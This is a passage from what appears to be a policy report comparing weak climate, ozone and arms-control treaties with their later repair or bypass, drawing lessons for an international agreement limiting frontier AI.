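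The lists were reasonable in 1992, when developed countries accounted for most past and current emissions and emissions per person in developing countries were still low. The negotiators also expected the lists to need updating, so they required members to review them by the end of 1998. Members also had to review the adequacy of the commitments at their first conference and again by the same 1998 deadline. But a country could be moved to a different list only if it agreed, and few had a reason to agree. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, yet neither moved to Annex I. The few countries that later joined Annex I were all European.

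### From Berlin to Kyoto

The climate treaty was weak, but its built-in review led members to start work on a stronger one about a year after it entered into force, much as the negotiators had intended. At the Berlin conference in the spring of 1995, governments agreed that developed countries' commitments were inadequate and that talks on new ones should finish by 1997. They also agreed to consider a proposal from small island states for developed countries to cut emissions by 20% by 2005, according to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996).

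The same decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for developing countries. According to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, these countries refused binding duties because developed countries were historically responsible for climate change, because their own priority was to end poverty, and because they were less able to pay. Yet India Water Portal also reports that people at the time expected the larger industrialising countries, taken together, to be among the biggest emitters within fifteen years. China's emissions alone overtook those of the United States about eleven years after the mandate. The mandate set no date or income level at which the exemption would end.

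In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for developed countries unless developing countries also took on scheduled commitments in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but the United States needs the support of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Every senator who voted had rejected the Berlin Mandate, the basis for the Kyoto talks, so no protocol could satisfy both the mandate and the Senate.

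The negotiators kept to the mandate. According to E-International Relations, the Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by a total of 5% from 1990 levels over 2008–2012. It set no limits for other countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

The exemption may have been an excuse for some senators. Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state, and the resolution's second condition would have let him oppose Kyoto even if China had accepted a target. American companies were lobbying against any targets. But a unanimous vote must have included senators who wanted action on climate change, and some of them might have supported a protocol that covered every country.

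### How the exemption hardened

The exemption soon became harder to change than its wording required. The Berlin Mandate covered only one round of talks, and the convention allows any developing country to volunteer for the duties of Annex I. But at Kyoto, negotiators dropped a draft article on voluntary targets for developing countries after China, India and others objected. A year later Argentina, the host of the annual conference, tried and failed to put voluntary commitments on the agenda. The second review of whether the convention's commitments were adequate, due by the end of 1998, ended without agreement because developing countries feared it would lead to new commitments for them.

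These episodes are the best evidence of lock-in from the climate treaties. Countries that did not want targets also stopped others from volunteering for them, presumably because one volunteer would have weakened the case for exempting the rest. In 2005, members of the Kyoto Protocol opened talks on what should follow its first period. Their decision, published by the UNFCCC (the climate convention's secretariat), again dealt with commitments for countries in Annex I.

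Depledge (2006), in *The Opposite of Learning*, argued that the climate talks were suffering from "ossification", meaning that negotiators could no longer absorb new information or ideas, or build trust with one another. In a shorter article, *Averting Ossification in MEAs* (2006), she described the symptoms. Delegates repeated old text because they couldn't approve anything new. They held difficult items "in abeyance", neither discussing them nor removing them from the agenda. They had put off action on emissions from aircraft and ships session after session, and new commitments for developing countries had become "almost a taboo topic".

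Depledge blames several things for this, including the division between rich and poor countries, obstruction by a small group of oil exporters, the absence of the United States and the need for consensus. She also suspects that some career negotiators had lowered their expectations so far that they accepted continued talks as a result. She thinks early compromises make later rounds harder because negotiators settle the easy questions first and agree on vague wording for the others, leaving the disputes to their successors.

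Her account only partly supports the lock-in argument. She found similar stagnation in the UN's talks on forests, where governments were still arguing over whether to have a binding treaty at all, so refusing a weak treaty does not protect against ossification. She also suggests that stagnation may be natural for a time, because national governments need to catch up with what they have agreed. Companies, cities and campaign groups often act in the meantime. Even within the climate talks, negotiators revived one stalled issue by renaming it. "Joint implementation", under which a country could pay for emission cuts elsewhere, was too controversial to discuss, but much the same idea succeeded as the "clean development mechanism".

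### The missing voting rule

The climate convention required its members to adopt rules of procedure at their first conference, and these could include majorities for particular decisions. At that conference, in Berlin, they could not agree on a majority, partly because oil exporters wanted to keep consensus for the most important decisions. Every conference since has applied the draft rules except the one on voting, so members decide matters of substance by consensus and would need consensus to change that. In 2011, Mexico and Papua New Guinea unsuccessfully proposed allowing votes as a last resort.

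The consensus rule has not always let one country block a decision. In 2010 the Mexican chair of the Cancún climate conference declared a set of decisions adopted over Bolivia's objection. But a chair can risk this only when the objector is isolated, and no chair could have overruled China or the United States this way.

A voting rule would probably have helped with obstruction by a few oil exporters, but not with the exemption for developing countries. Annex I lists only about forty of the convention's nearly two hundred members. If a two-thirds majority could have changed the commitments, developing countries could have kept their exemption and tightened the limits on everyone else, and rich countries would have left or refused to join. The whaling treaty also shows the limits of voting. Its members can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority, yet Depledge counts it among the stagnant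 treaties because countries for and against whaling are so sharply divided.

### Copenhagen and Paris

Bodansky and Diringer describe how, for about fifteen years before 2009, the climate talks aimed mainly to establish and then extend a binding system. Most governments expected a binding result from the Copenhagen conference that December, but it produced the Copenhagen Accord, a non-binding text that the conference did not formally adopt. The accord still began to loosen developing countries' exemption, because China, India and others put forward their own plans. It listed these in a separate appendix from developed countries' targets.

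Two years later, in Durban, governments decided to negotiate an agreement that would apply to all of them. They completed it in Paris in December 2015. The Paris Agreement requires every member to submit a national target, called a nationally determined contribution, and update it every five years. Each government chooses its own target and is not obliged to meet it. *The Evolving Climate Regime* describes this as a move from seeking a negotiated "global deal" to letting each country pledge its own contribution.

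Governments adopted the Berlin exemption in 1995 and took nearly seventeen years to undo it in principle, at Durban. They took more than twenty years to replace it with duties for everyone, at Paris, which came twenty-three and a half years after the lists were drafted in 1992. The change is still incomplete because, in practice, the countries on the 1992 list of donors are still the ones required to provide finance.

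These numbers probably overstate the damage from the lists. Even without them, China would have had reasons to refuse a target while its economy was growing by about 10% a year. Once its leaders wanted to limit emissions, partly because of air pollution in their cities, they announced a target jointly with President Obama in November 2014, and the Paris Agreement followed thirteen months later. This fits the view that treaty terms follow political will. The lists did the most harm when the rules held back willing countries, as when Argentina was ready to volunteer for a target but could not get the subject discussed.

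The Paris Agreement extended emissions targets from the few countries that had them under Kyoto to nearly all countries, but in exchange its members gave up making the targets binding. Nonbinding targets also suited the American government, because President Obama could join without a vote in the Senate.

### Partial cuts in Montreal

Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the members of the 1985 ozone convention were too uncertain to commit to specific measures, so they committed to research instead. Two months after they signed it, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

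The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set the first limits, but they were far from a ban. The UN Environment Programme's page *Article 2* gives the original terms. Each member had to freeze its consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, were subject only to a later freeze. Countries could produce somewhat more than these limits to supply developing countries, and a clause let some governments count factories still under construction.

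One provision made it easier to continue cutting than to stop. The final step, from 80% to 50%, would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the members voting, representing at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

Like the Berlin Mandate, the Montreal Protocol set easier terms for developing countries. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay each step by ten years, but the original terms required them to make the same cuts as everyone else after that. Eligibility depended on a measurable quantity, whereas the climate convention relied on a list that a country could refuse to join. China and India joined only after developed countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help them pay for substitutes.

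### Tightening the limits

Members replaced the 1987 schedule twice in five years. The table shows the required cuts in CFCs for developed countries, compared with 1986.

| Meeting | Required cuts in CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

In Copenhagen, before the first cut in the original schedule took effect, members replaced the planned 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 with a complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. In London and Copenhagen, members also added other chemicals to the treaty, including several that companies were using in place of CFCs.

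Members made many of these changes through the adjustment procedure, which lets them tighten existing limits without a new treaty or another round of ratification. A proposal must be based on the scientific and economic assessments that the protocol requires at regular intervals, and members must receive it at least six months before they meet. If they try and fail to reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change. The original rule also required that majority to account for at least half of all members' consumption of the controlled substances. An adopted change binds every member, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

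Suppose sixty members of the ozone treaty vote on an earlier phase-out and forty-five support it. That is more than two thirds, but the change fails if those forty-five account for only 40% of consumption. This consumption test protected big consumers, mostly rich countries, from being outvoted by small ones. In London, members agreed to replace it with a requirement for separate majorities of developed and developing countries. The climate convention's members never agreed on a comparable voting rule.

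An adjustment can be very small. In 1995 members lowered a figure in the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which were temporary substitutes for CFCs, by replacing the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight", according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. Under an ordinary amendment procedure, each government would have had to decide whether to ratify that change.

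The adjustment procedure covers only chemicals that are already in the protocol. Adding new ones requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments used both procedures at the London meeting in 1990. According to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), members adopted the adjustments on 29 June 1990, and they entered into force about eight months later, on 7 March 1991. The London amendment took about twenty-five months, entering into force in August 1992. The climate treaties had no such faster procedure. Governments agreed on a second round of Kyoto targets, for 2013 to 2020, in December 2012, but that amendment did not enter into force until 31 December 2020.

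The Montreal Protocol's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Later, they also had to restrict CFC exports to non-members and imports from them of products containing CFCs. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and the loss would grow as others joined. A member that left because it disliked an adjustment would face the same restrictions. This meets Barrett's condition that each member must prefer staying to leaving. The Kyoto Protocol had no such rules, so the United States could refuse to ratify it without losing any trade.

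The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, which replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but warm the climate. Developed countries had to cut HFCs by 10% in 2019 and must reach 85% by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states have a slower schedule that ends with an 85% cut in 2047. Each percentage is measured against a baseline for the country's group.

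| | Climate | Ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | 1992, with a non-binding aim for developed countries | 1985, with no binding limits |
| First binding cuts | Agreed 1997, in force 2005 | Agreed 1987, in force 1989 |
| Size of first cuts | 5% in total for industrialised countries | 50% for developed countries |
| Developing countries | Exempt, with no end date | Ten years' delay, then the same cuts |
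| Changing the limits | Consensus, then ratification | Adjustment by vote if consensus fails |
| Cost of staying out | No trade penalty | Restrictions on trade |
| Result | Self-set targets for all from 2015 | CFCs phased out by 1996 in developed countries and 2010 in developing ones |

### Rules or circumstances

The ozone treaties had better rules, but they also dealt with an easier problem. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, with the American firm DuPont alone making about a quarter, whereas almost every household and business produces greenhouse gases. Substitutes for CFCs were readily available, the cost was modest, and the science became clear at a convenient time. All these differences favoured ozone, and any of them could explain its better results, so comparing the two cases cannot properly separate their effects, although the timing of events helps somewhat.

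Clearer science explains when governments tightened the ozone limits, but better evidence was not enough by itself to change a treaty's first terms. When governments signed the ozone protocol in 1987, they did not yet have firm evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone loss. That evidence arrived over the next six months, and the London and Copenhagen cuts followed. Climate science also became much more certain between 1995 and 2007, yet the Berlin exemption stayed in place.

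The availability of substitutes is a stronger explanation, as Downs argued about American chemical companies, though regulation was partly responsible for those substitutes. DuPont scaled back its search for alternatives to CFCs around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked possible. The treaty's 50% cut then guaranteed a market for whoever found a replacement. A partial first treaty can therefore make a stricter one cheaper to comply with, if the first is demanding enough to change what companies invest in. The climate convention's non-binding aim did not guarantee companies a market in this way.

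Cost may matter most. American government economists concluded in 1987 that the Montreal Protocol would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, mainly because it would prevent skin cancers. The country would have gained from cutting its own CFCs even if many others had not cut theirs. Influential estimates found that Kyoto would cost the United States more than it was worth. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988, including the procedure that let other countries tighten American limits by vote. Nine years later it rejected Kyoto's basic terms by 95 to 0. Governments seem to accept strong amendment rules when they don't expect to lose much by them, and this selection effect could make such rules look more powerful than they are.

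HFCs offer a better test, because the treaty and its members stayed nearly the same while the chemicals changed. Several governments first proposed adding HFCs in 2009. India, China and the Gulf states resisted, since their industries were growing and substitutes for hot climates were expensive. For several years members could not agree to open formal negotiations. They took seven years to reach the Kigali Amendment, compared with less than three between the Montreal conference and the London Amendment. The ozone negotiations also stalled when important members' interests conflicted, which suggests that circumstances mattered more than rules. But they did not stall for twenty years. Members could settle the dispute by giving reluctant countries later dates, as they had in 1987, and they already had a fund to help pay.

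The adjustment procedure probably spared members months or years of ratification but did not create their willingness to tighten controls. They have reached consensus on every adjustment, although the possibility of a vote may have made reluctant governments more willing to compromise.

As with CFCs, a few companies control a crucial part of the supply for AI, in this case the most advanced chips. But the countries that would have to accept the tightest limits expect large gains from continuing to develop AI, as with fossil fuels, and no substitute offers the same gains without the danger. A first AI treaty could also repeat the mistake of the climate lists by naming the countries whose companies must report large training runs. If a company elsewhere caught up, its government would have a reason to defend its exemption. A duty that applied to any country with more than a set amount of computing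 power would avoid this.

### Where the self-set targets leave the climate

The Paris Agreement fixed the problem of who was covered, but its members have not promised enough. New national targets were due in February 2025, and Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one by that September. By UNEP's latest assessment, published on 21 October 2026, around two thirds of all countries had submitted one, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary.

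If governments fully carried out these pledges, global emissions would fall by 5 to 8% by 2030 and by 11 to 15% by 2035, compared with 2025. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares these figures with the cuts of 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035 that UNEP thinks are needed for the best remaining path to the Paris goals. Even on that path, warming would pass the agreement's 1.5°C limit and peak at about 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling.

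Warming would reach about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries fully delivered their pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If they also met their longer-term promises to reach net zero emissions, warming would be about 2.1°C. A year earlier, UNEP expected lower warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept their pledges, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes the increase to upward revisions of past emissions and the formal withdrawal of the United States from the Paris Agreement.

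The Senate's main objection of 1997 does not apply to the Paris Agreement, because China has a target under it and the United States can choose its own. The United States has still left twice, which makes it harder to blame the Berlin exemption for its absence from Kyoto. Some American opposition was evidently to any limits on emissions, and better terms in 1995 would not have removed it.

The Paris Agreement may still have helped slow the growth of emissions. Carbon Brief reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but solar and wind power have also spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and nobody can say how much of the slowdown is due to the agreement.

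The UNEP assessment also allows a rough estimate of how much warming the long delay could have added. Five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add around 0.1°C to peak warming, so the twenty years between Berlin and Paris would account for at most about 0.4°C. The exemption itself must have added a good deal less, because emissions were lower for most of that period and no treaty that governments might have signed in 1995 would have stopped them altogether.

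## How weak arms-control treaties were repaired, bypassed or left as they were

Arms control treaties are a closer comparison for AI than ozone or climate treaties, at least for governments that see AI as a source of military power. Many arms treaties left out something important, usually because one side refused to accept it. In some cases governments closed the gap later. In others, willing states acted without the reluctant ones, or the gap remained. Sometimes governments began to compete in whatever the treaty had left out.

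### Nuclear inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, each government lists its nuclear sites and keeps accounts of the material there. Inspectors measure and sample the material, install cameras, and check the results against the accounts. This works well against a government that takes uranium from a declared plant, and no government is known to have tried to take a significant quantity that way. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret sites that the inspectors missed.

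Baker collects several explanations for this gap, although he notes that the experts who offer them cite little evidence. By these accounts, negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and thought most countries lacked the skill to build everything a bomb programme needs. They also had no good way to search for hidden sites and thought governments would never let inspectors roam freely.

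After the Gulf War of 1991, the agency learned that Iraq had come close to making a bomb, partly in buildings next to ones that the agency's inspectors visited. The standard agreement already allowed the agency to check that a country had declared all its nuclear material, and its drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to the material that a government reported. But the agency had hardly used this right in twenty years, and many people believed it didn't exist. Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's board confirmed that it did. Inspectors began to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of secret work, and in 1993 the agency demanded access to two more sites in North Korea, which refused. Part of the weakness had been habit, which the board could change quickly because no country had to ratify the change.

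The rest of the repair needed new legal powers. The Additional Protocol, which the board approved as a model in May 1997, requires governments to report on their whole nuclear industry, including research and equipment factories that hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site and, with some limits, take samples elsewhere in the country. But each country has to accept the protocol separately. According to the IAEA, 64 had signed by September 2002 and only 27 were applying it. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 countries that had the standard agreement without the protocol at the end of 2024. In June 2026, 140 countries had both the agreement and the protocol, according to a statement to the board published by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c)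 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026).

The Japanese statement calls the two agreements together "the current verification standard". Brazil opposes this because it regards the protocol as voluntary, Hiroshima for Peace reports. Baker suggests that the older reading of the treaty may have persisted. Governments decided early on that the duty to accept inspections meant accepting the standard agreement, partly because no protocol existed yet, and many still read it that way. This is the best evidence of lock-in from the nuclear case, and it matters because a country can refuse the protocol or stop applying it. Iran began applying it provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

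Baker knows of no country that has tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while applying the protocol. This good record is also partly a selection effect, because a government that plans to build such a plant has an obvious reason not to sign.

Even so, holding out for better inspections in 1968 would probably have failed. The agency's first inspection system had covered only research and experimental reactors. At that stage, according to an agency history that Baker quotes, governments would have seen unannounced inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". They accepted stricter inspections after some years under weaker ones, and when Iraq's programme came to light, the agency already existed and had trained inspectors, so governments could strengthen it.

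### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their production or storage. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that its members made this promise only to one another. A government could still use gas against rebels, a colony or a country that had not joined, and it could retaliate against a member that used gas first. Many governments stated this in formal reservations when they joined. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* adds that the agreement has no verification, and that these reservations turned it into a promise not to use such weapons first.

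A ban on producing poison gas was not a realistic alternative in 1925. When Britain raised poison gas at the League of Nations in 1920, the League's military advisers replied that limiting production in peacetime would not prevent use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani thought gas production would be even harder to stop than gun production. Many of the chemicals had ordinary commercial uses, as AI chips do now. According to Zanders, officials had little wish to restrict gas at all and acted mainly because the press and public were watching.

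At the Washington conference of 1921–22, five powers agreed on a treaty that banned gas warfare and restricted submarines. It never entered into force because France objected to the submarine rules and refused to ratify it. A narrower treaty in 1925 banned gas warfare without restricting submarines.

Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) presents the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons as a necessary first step, because negotiators came to see that they could not legally restrict any other activity until they had banned use worldwide. If so, the next step for chemical weapons, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, took 68 years. In the meantime, Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s although it had joined the Protocol, and about 25 countries were developing chemical weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, according to UNODA's *Chemical Weapons*.

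In the late 1960s Britain proposed banning biological weapons before chemical ones because that looked easier. The choice resembles the one between a partial AI treaty and a full one. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries objected, partly because they feared that a separate treaty would delay a ban on chemical weapons. They eventually gave way, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 commits its members to work towards a chemical ban. Walker, who has written a history of that ban, dates the start of serious negotiations to April 1984, twelve years after the convention. The commitment evidently did little to speed up the chemical ban.

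The talks began in earnest one month after a UN report on Iraqi chemical attacks, when Vice President George Bush presented an American draft. The OPCW (2020), the organisation that now inspects chemical plants, lists several events that moved the talks forward: better relations between the superpowers, Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, an American-Soviet agreement to destroy most of their chemical stockpiles, and fear of gas during the Gulf War. But the worldwide talks lost some of their urgency once Washington and Moscow had begun to deal with their own arsenals, and the Gulf War restored it. Governments finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and signed it in January 1993, and it came into force in 1997. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons, requires members to destroy those they have, and provides for inspections.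 Members promise "never under any circumstances" to break these duties, so they no longer have a right to retaliate with gas if an enemy violates the treaty.

For most of those 68 years, powerful governments wanted chemical weapons, so it is hard to blame the delay on the Protocol. The Protocol may have helped at the end, because it made Iraq's attacks a violation of a specific rule. Zanders notes that it also gave the UN a legal basis for its 1987 procedure for investigating such attacks.

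### Landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have sometimes bypassed a weak treaty by negotiating outside the forum that produced it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 1980, has separate protocols on different weapons, and its members decide by consensus. The same forum now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. In May 1996, after a campaign to ban antipersonnel landmines, the convention's members agreed only to tighten the existing rules. Mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them, and mines outside fenced and guarded areas had to self-destruct, usually within thirty days. Governments could delay both requirements for nine years.

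Canada, disappointed with this result, invited governments that wanted a full ban to Ottawa that October. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return and sign one by the end of 1997. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before some of the duties applied, and the others refused. In December 1997, nineteen months after the weak rules, 122 governments signed a complete ban on the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines.

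This is probably the best counterexample to the claim that weak treaties block strong ones. The veto in Geneva stopped the 1980 convention from becoming a ban, but willing states wrote a ban elsewhere, and their disappointment with the weak rules seems to have hastened it. Campaigners could also say that the ban came seventeen years after the weak rules, and it binds only the states that joined. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas did not.

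The weak rules later proved useful. All of these countries except North Korea accepted the 1996 rules, so most of the states that refused the ban are at least bound to make their mines detectable. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave formal notice that they were withdrawing from the ban. The first three left that December, and the other two left early in 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for this. The five that withdrew are still bound by the 1996 rules, without which they would have gone from a complete ban to almost no specific limits.

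With cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, the order was reversed, and a ban came before the draft of a weaker treaty. In 2006, governments in the Geneva forum could not agree to negotiate even limits. Norway began separate talks, and in Dublin in May 2008, 107 governments adopted a ban. The main producers, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, again stayed out. They continued to negotiate in Geneva, and by November 2011 they had a draft that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Governments could have kept newer ones that met certain technical standards, and some could have delayed complying for up to twelve years.

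The 2011 draft treaty on cluster munitions failed because fifty states rejected it and the forum negotiating it works by consensus. Most of those states had already joined or signed the existing treaty banning the weapons. They argued that governments had never before adopted a humanitarian treaty weaker than one already in force, and that the new text would give legal approval to weapons the ban was meant to stigmatise. The American government replied that the draft would have immediately prohibited more than two million of its own cluster munitions, about a third of its stockpile.

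The 2011 vote is the closest case in this history to a test of holding out, because the ambitious states were offered a weak text and rejected it. In the fifteen years since, none of the largest producers has joined the ban. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first member to leave the ban. Rejecting the weak text did protect the ban from a competing standard, and perhaps more members would have left if they could have moved to a respectable weaker treaty. But the five countries that left the landmine ban had belonged to a weaker treaty for decades, and they left because they feared Russia. The refusal seems to have done more harm than good, although nobody can know whether the producers would have obeyed the weaker treaty in wartime.

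Bypassing a weak treaty with a new one among willing countries works better for weapons such as landmines than it would for AI. A country that stops laying mines spares its own farmers and soldiers even if its neighbours keep laying them, but stopping work on superintelligence gives a country little protection if another builds it. The withdrawals of 2025 also suggest that a treaty among willing countries is fragile when members start to fear a country outside it.

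### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has had no verification for 54 years. Governments did not think they needed much verification when they wrote it. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and many military planners thought such weapons too slow and unreliable to be worth having. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the world learned of this violation from defectors, not through the treaty.

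A scandal is not always enough to repair a treaty. President Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992, soon after inspectors had exposed Iraq's nuclear one, but his admission did not add inspections to the biological treaty. Its members started to write a verification protocol in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It provided for declarations of relevant laboratories, visits to them, and investigations of suspicious sites. That July the American government rejected the draft and said that editing could not save it. It believed that inspections would miss cheats, yet could expose company secrets and its own research on defences. In December it proposed to end the negotiating group's mandate. The treaty's review conference then broke up for a year, and the group never met again.

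Wasil and colleagues emphasise the worry that inspections would expose company secrets. American chemical companies had helped to design the inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but American drug companies opposed the biological ones. Biology is also harder to inspect. A dangerous chemical arsenal fills warehouses, while a biological one can start from a small vial and equipment that vaccine factories use. So the same governments, in the same decade, repaired the ban on chemical weapons but not the ban on biological ones, and the most likely reasons are the risk to company secrets and the difficulty of inspection. These reasons would have applied equally if governments had refused to sign the weak biological treaty in 1972 and tried to write one with inspections in the 1990s.

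But the weak treaty may have affected what happened after 2001. The other members could have adopted the protocol among themselves, as supporters of a landmine ban had done four years earlier. Instead, they went back to regular meetings under the old treaty. Jupille and colleagues' theory would predict this, since it holds that governments keep returning to the institution that already deals with a subject. The old treaty's permanent office has only about four staff, compared with around 500 at the OPCW.

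Talks on verification have restarted but are moving slowly. In December 2022 the members set up a working group to consider ways to strengthen the treaty, including measures on compliance and verification, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025. The group, which also works by consensus, had not agreed on a package by the end of its sixth session in August 2025. The following month President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI-based verification system, but he gave few details. The next full review of the treaty is due by the end of 2027.

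### Cruisers and warheads

A partial treaty can also push competition into whatever it leaves out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers. It limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns each, but did not limit how many a navy could build.

Most existing cruisers were well below that size. The limit was high partly because Britain wanted to keep some unusually large ones it had just built. But once the treaty set a maximum, no navy wanted to build cruisers smaller than those its rivals might build, so the maximum became the normal size. The United States authorised eight large cruisers in 1924 and fifteen more in 1929, while Britain and Japan built their own. In this case the early figure persisted, which is consistent with the lock-in argument, but it persisted because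 shipbuilders treated it as a target, not because negotiators used it as a reference point.

The naval powers tried to close the Washington treaty's gap on cruisers in Geneva in 1927 and failed, because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer large ones. They succeeded in London in 1930, when the Depression had made shipbuilding hard to afford. The new treaty allowed the United States eighteen heavy cruisers, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits. The London treaty also created another gap, because it classified cruisers by the size of their guns. Japan designed its *Mogami* class as large ships with guns just small enough to count as light cruisers. In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the Washington treaty, and after both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, it fitted the ships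 with eight-inch guns.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) followed a similar pattern. As Downs and colleagues describe, the 1972 interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. The United States had already begun to fit several warheads to one missile. Its 550 Minuteman III missiles carried three each, for a total of 1,650, and the Poseidon missiles on its submarines typically carried about ten each.

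| | Strategic warheads and bombs, 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 5,700 | about 9,200 |
| Soviet Union | about 2,500 | about 5,000 |

These are American government estimates, and other totals vary with how bombers are counted. By these estimates, the two arsenals combined grew by more than 70% in seven years under an agreement that both sides broadly kept.

What each treaty limited depended on what the two sides could check. The Soviet government refused inspections because it feared espionage, so SALT I relied on satellites, which could show how many missile silos there were but not how many warheads each missile carried. Baker describes how inspections were introduced later, for intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty and then for long-range missiles under START I in 1991. START I, signed nineteen years after SALT I, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under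 its counting rules. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors could look at the front of an opened missile with a soft cover over the warheads, which let them count the warheads without learning how they were made. An AI treaty would need a similar way for inspectors to check what a data centre is doing without seeing the model.

SALT I mostly failed to stop the competition in warheads, though it may have made it slightly worse by closing off the alternative of building more launchers. American engineers had developed multiple-warhead missiles in the 1960s, and the first went into service in 1970. During the talks, both governments proposed restrictions on multiple warheads, but with conditions that the other was sure to reject. The United States was ahead and did not want to give up its lead, although the Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles within a few years.

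This repair did not last either. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits.

The AI equivalent of launchers would be whatever is easiest to count, probably chips or the computation used in a training run. If a treaty capped training runs but not research into better algorithms, companies would have more reason to fund that research. Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict algorithm research too.

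### Comparing the cases

The table counts years from the signature or adoption of the weak agreement to the signature or adoption of the stronger one.

| Weak agreement | What it left out | Years until the gap closed | What closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Number of cruisers | 8, for three of the five powers; open again after 1936 | London treaty, when money was short |
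| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Production, stockpiles, inspections | 68 | Chemical Weapons Convention, after Iraqi attacks and the end of the Cold War |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Effective checks for secret sites | 29, for countries that accept the Additional Protocol | Discovery of Iraq's programme |
| SALT I, 1972 | Number of warheads | 19; open again since 2026 | START I, as the Cold War ended |
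| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Verification | Still open after 54 | Nothing so far |
| Landmine rules, 1996 | A ban | Under 2, for countries that joined the Ottawa treaty | Willing states left the consensus forum |
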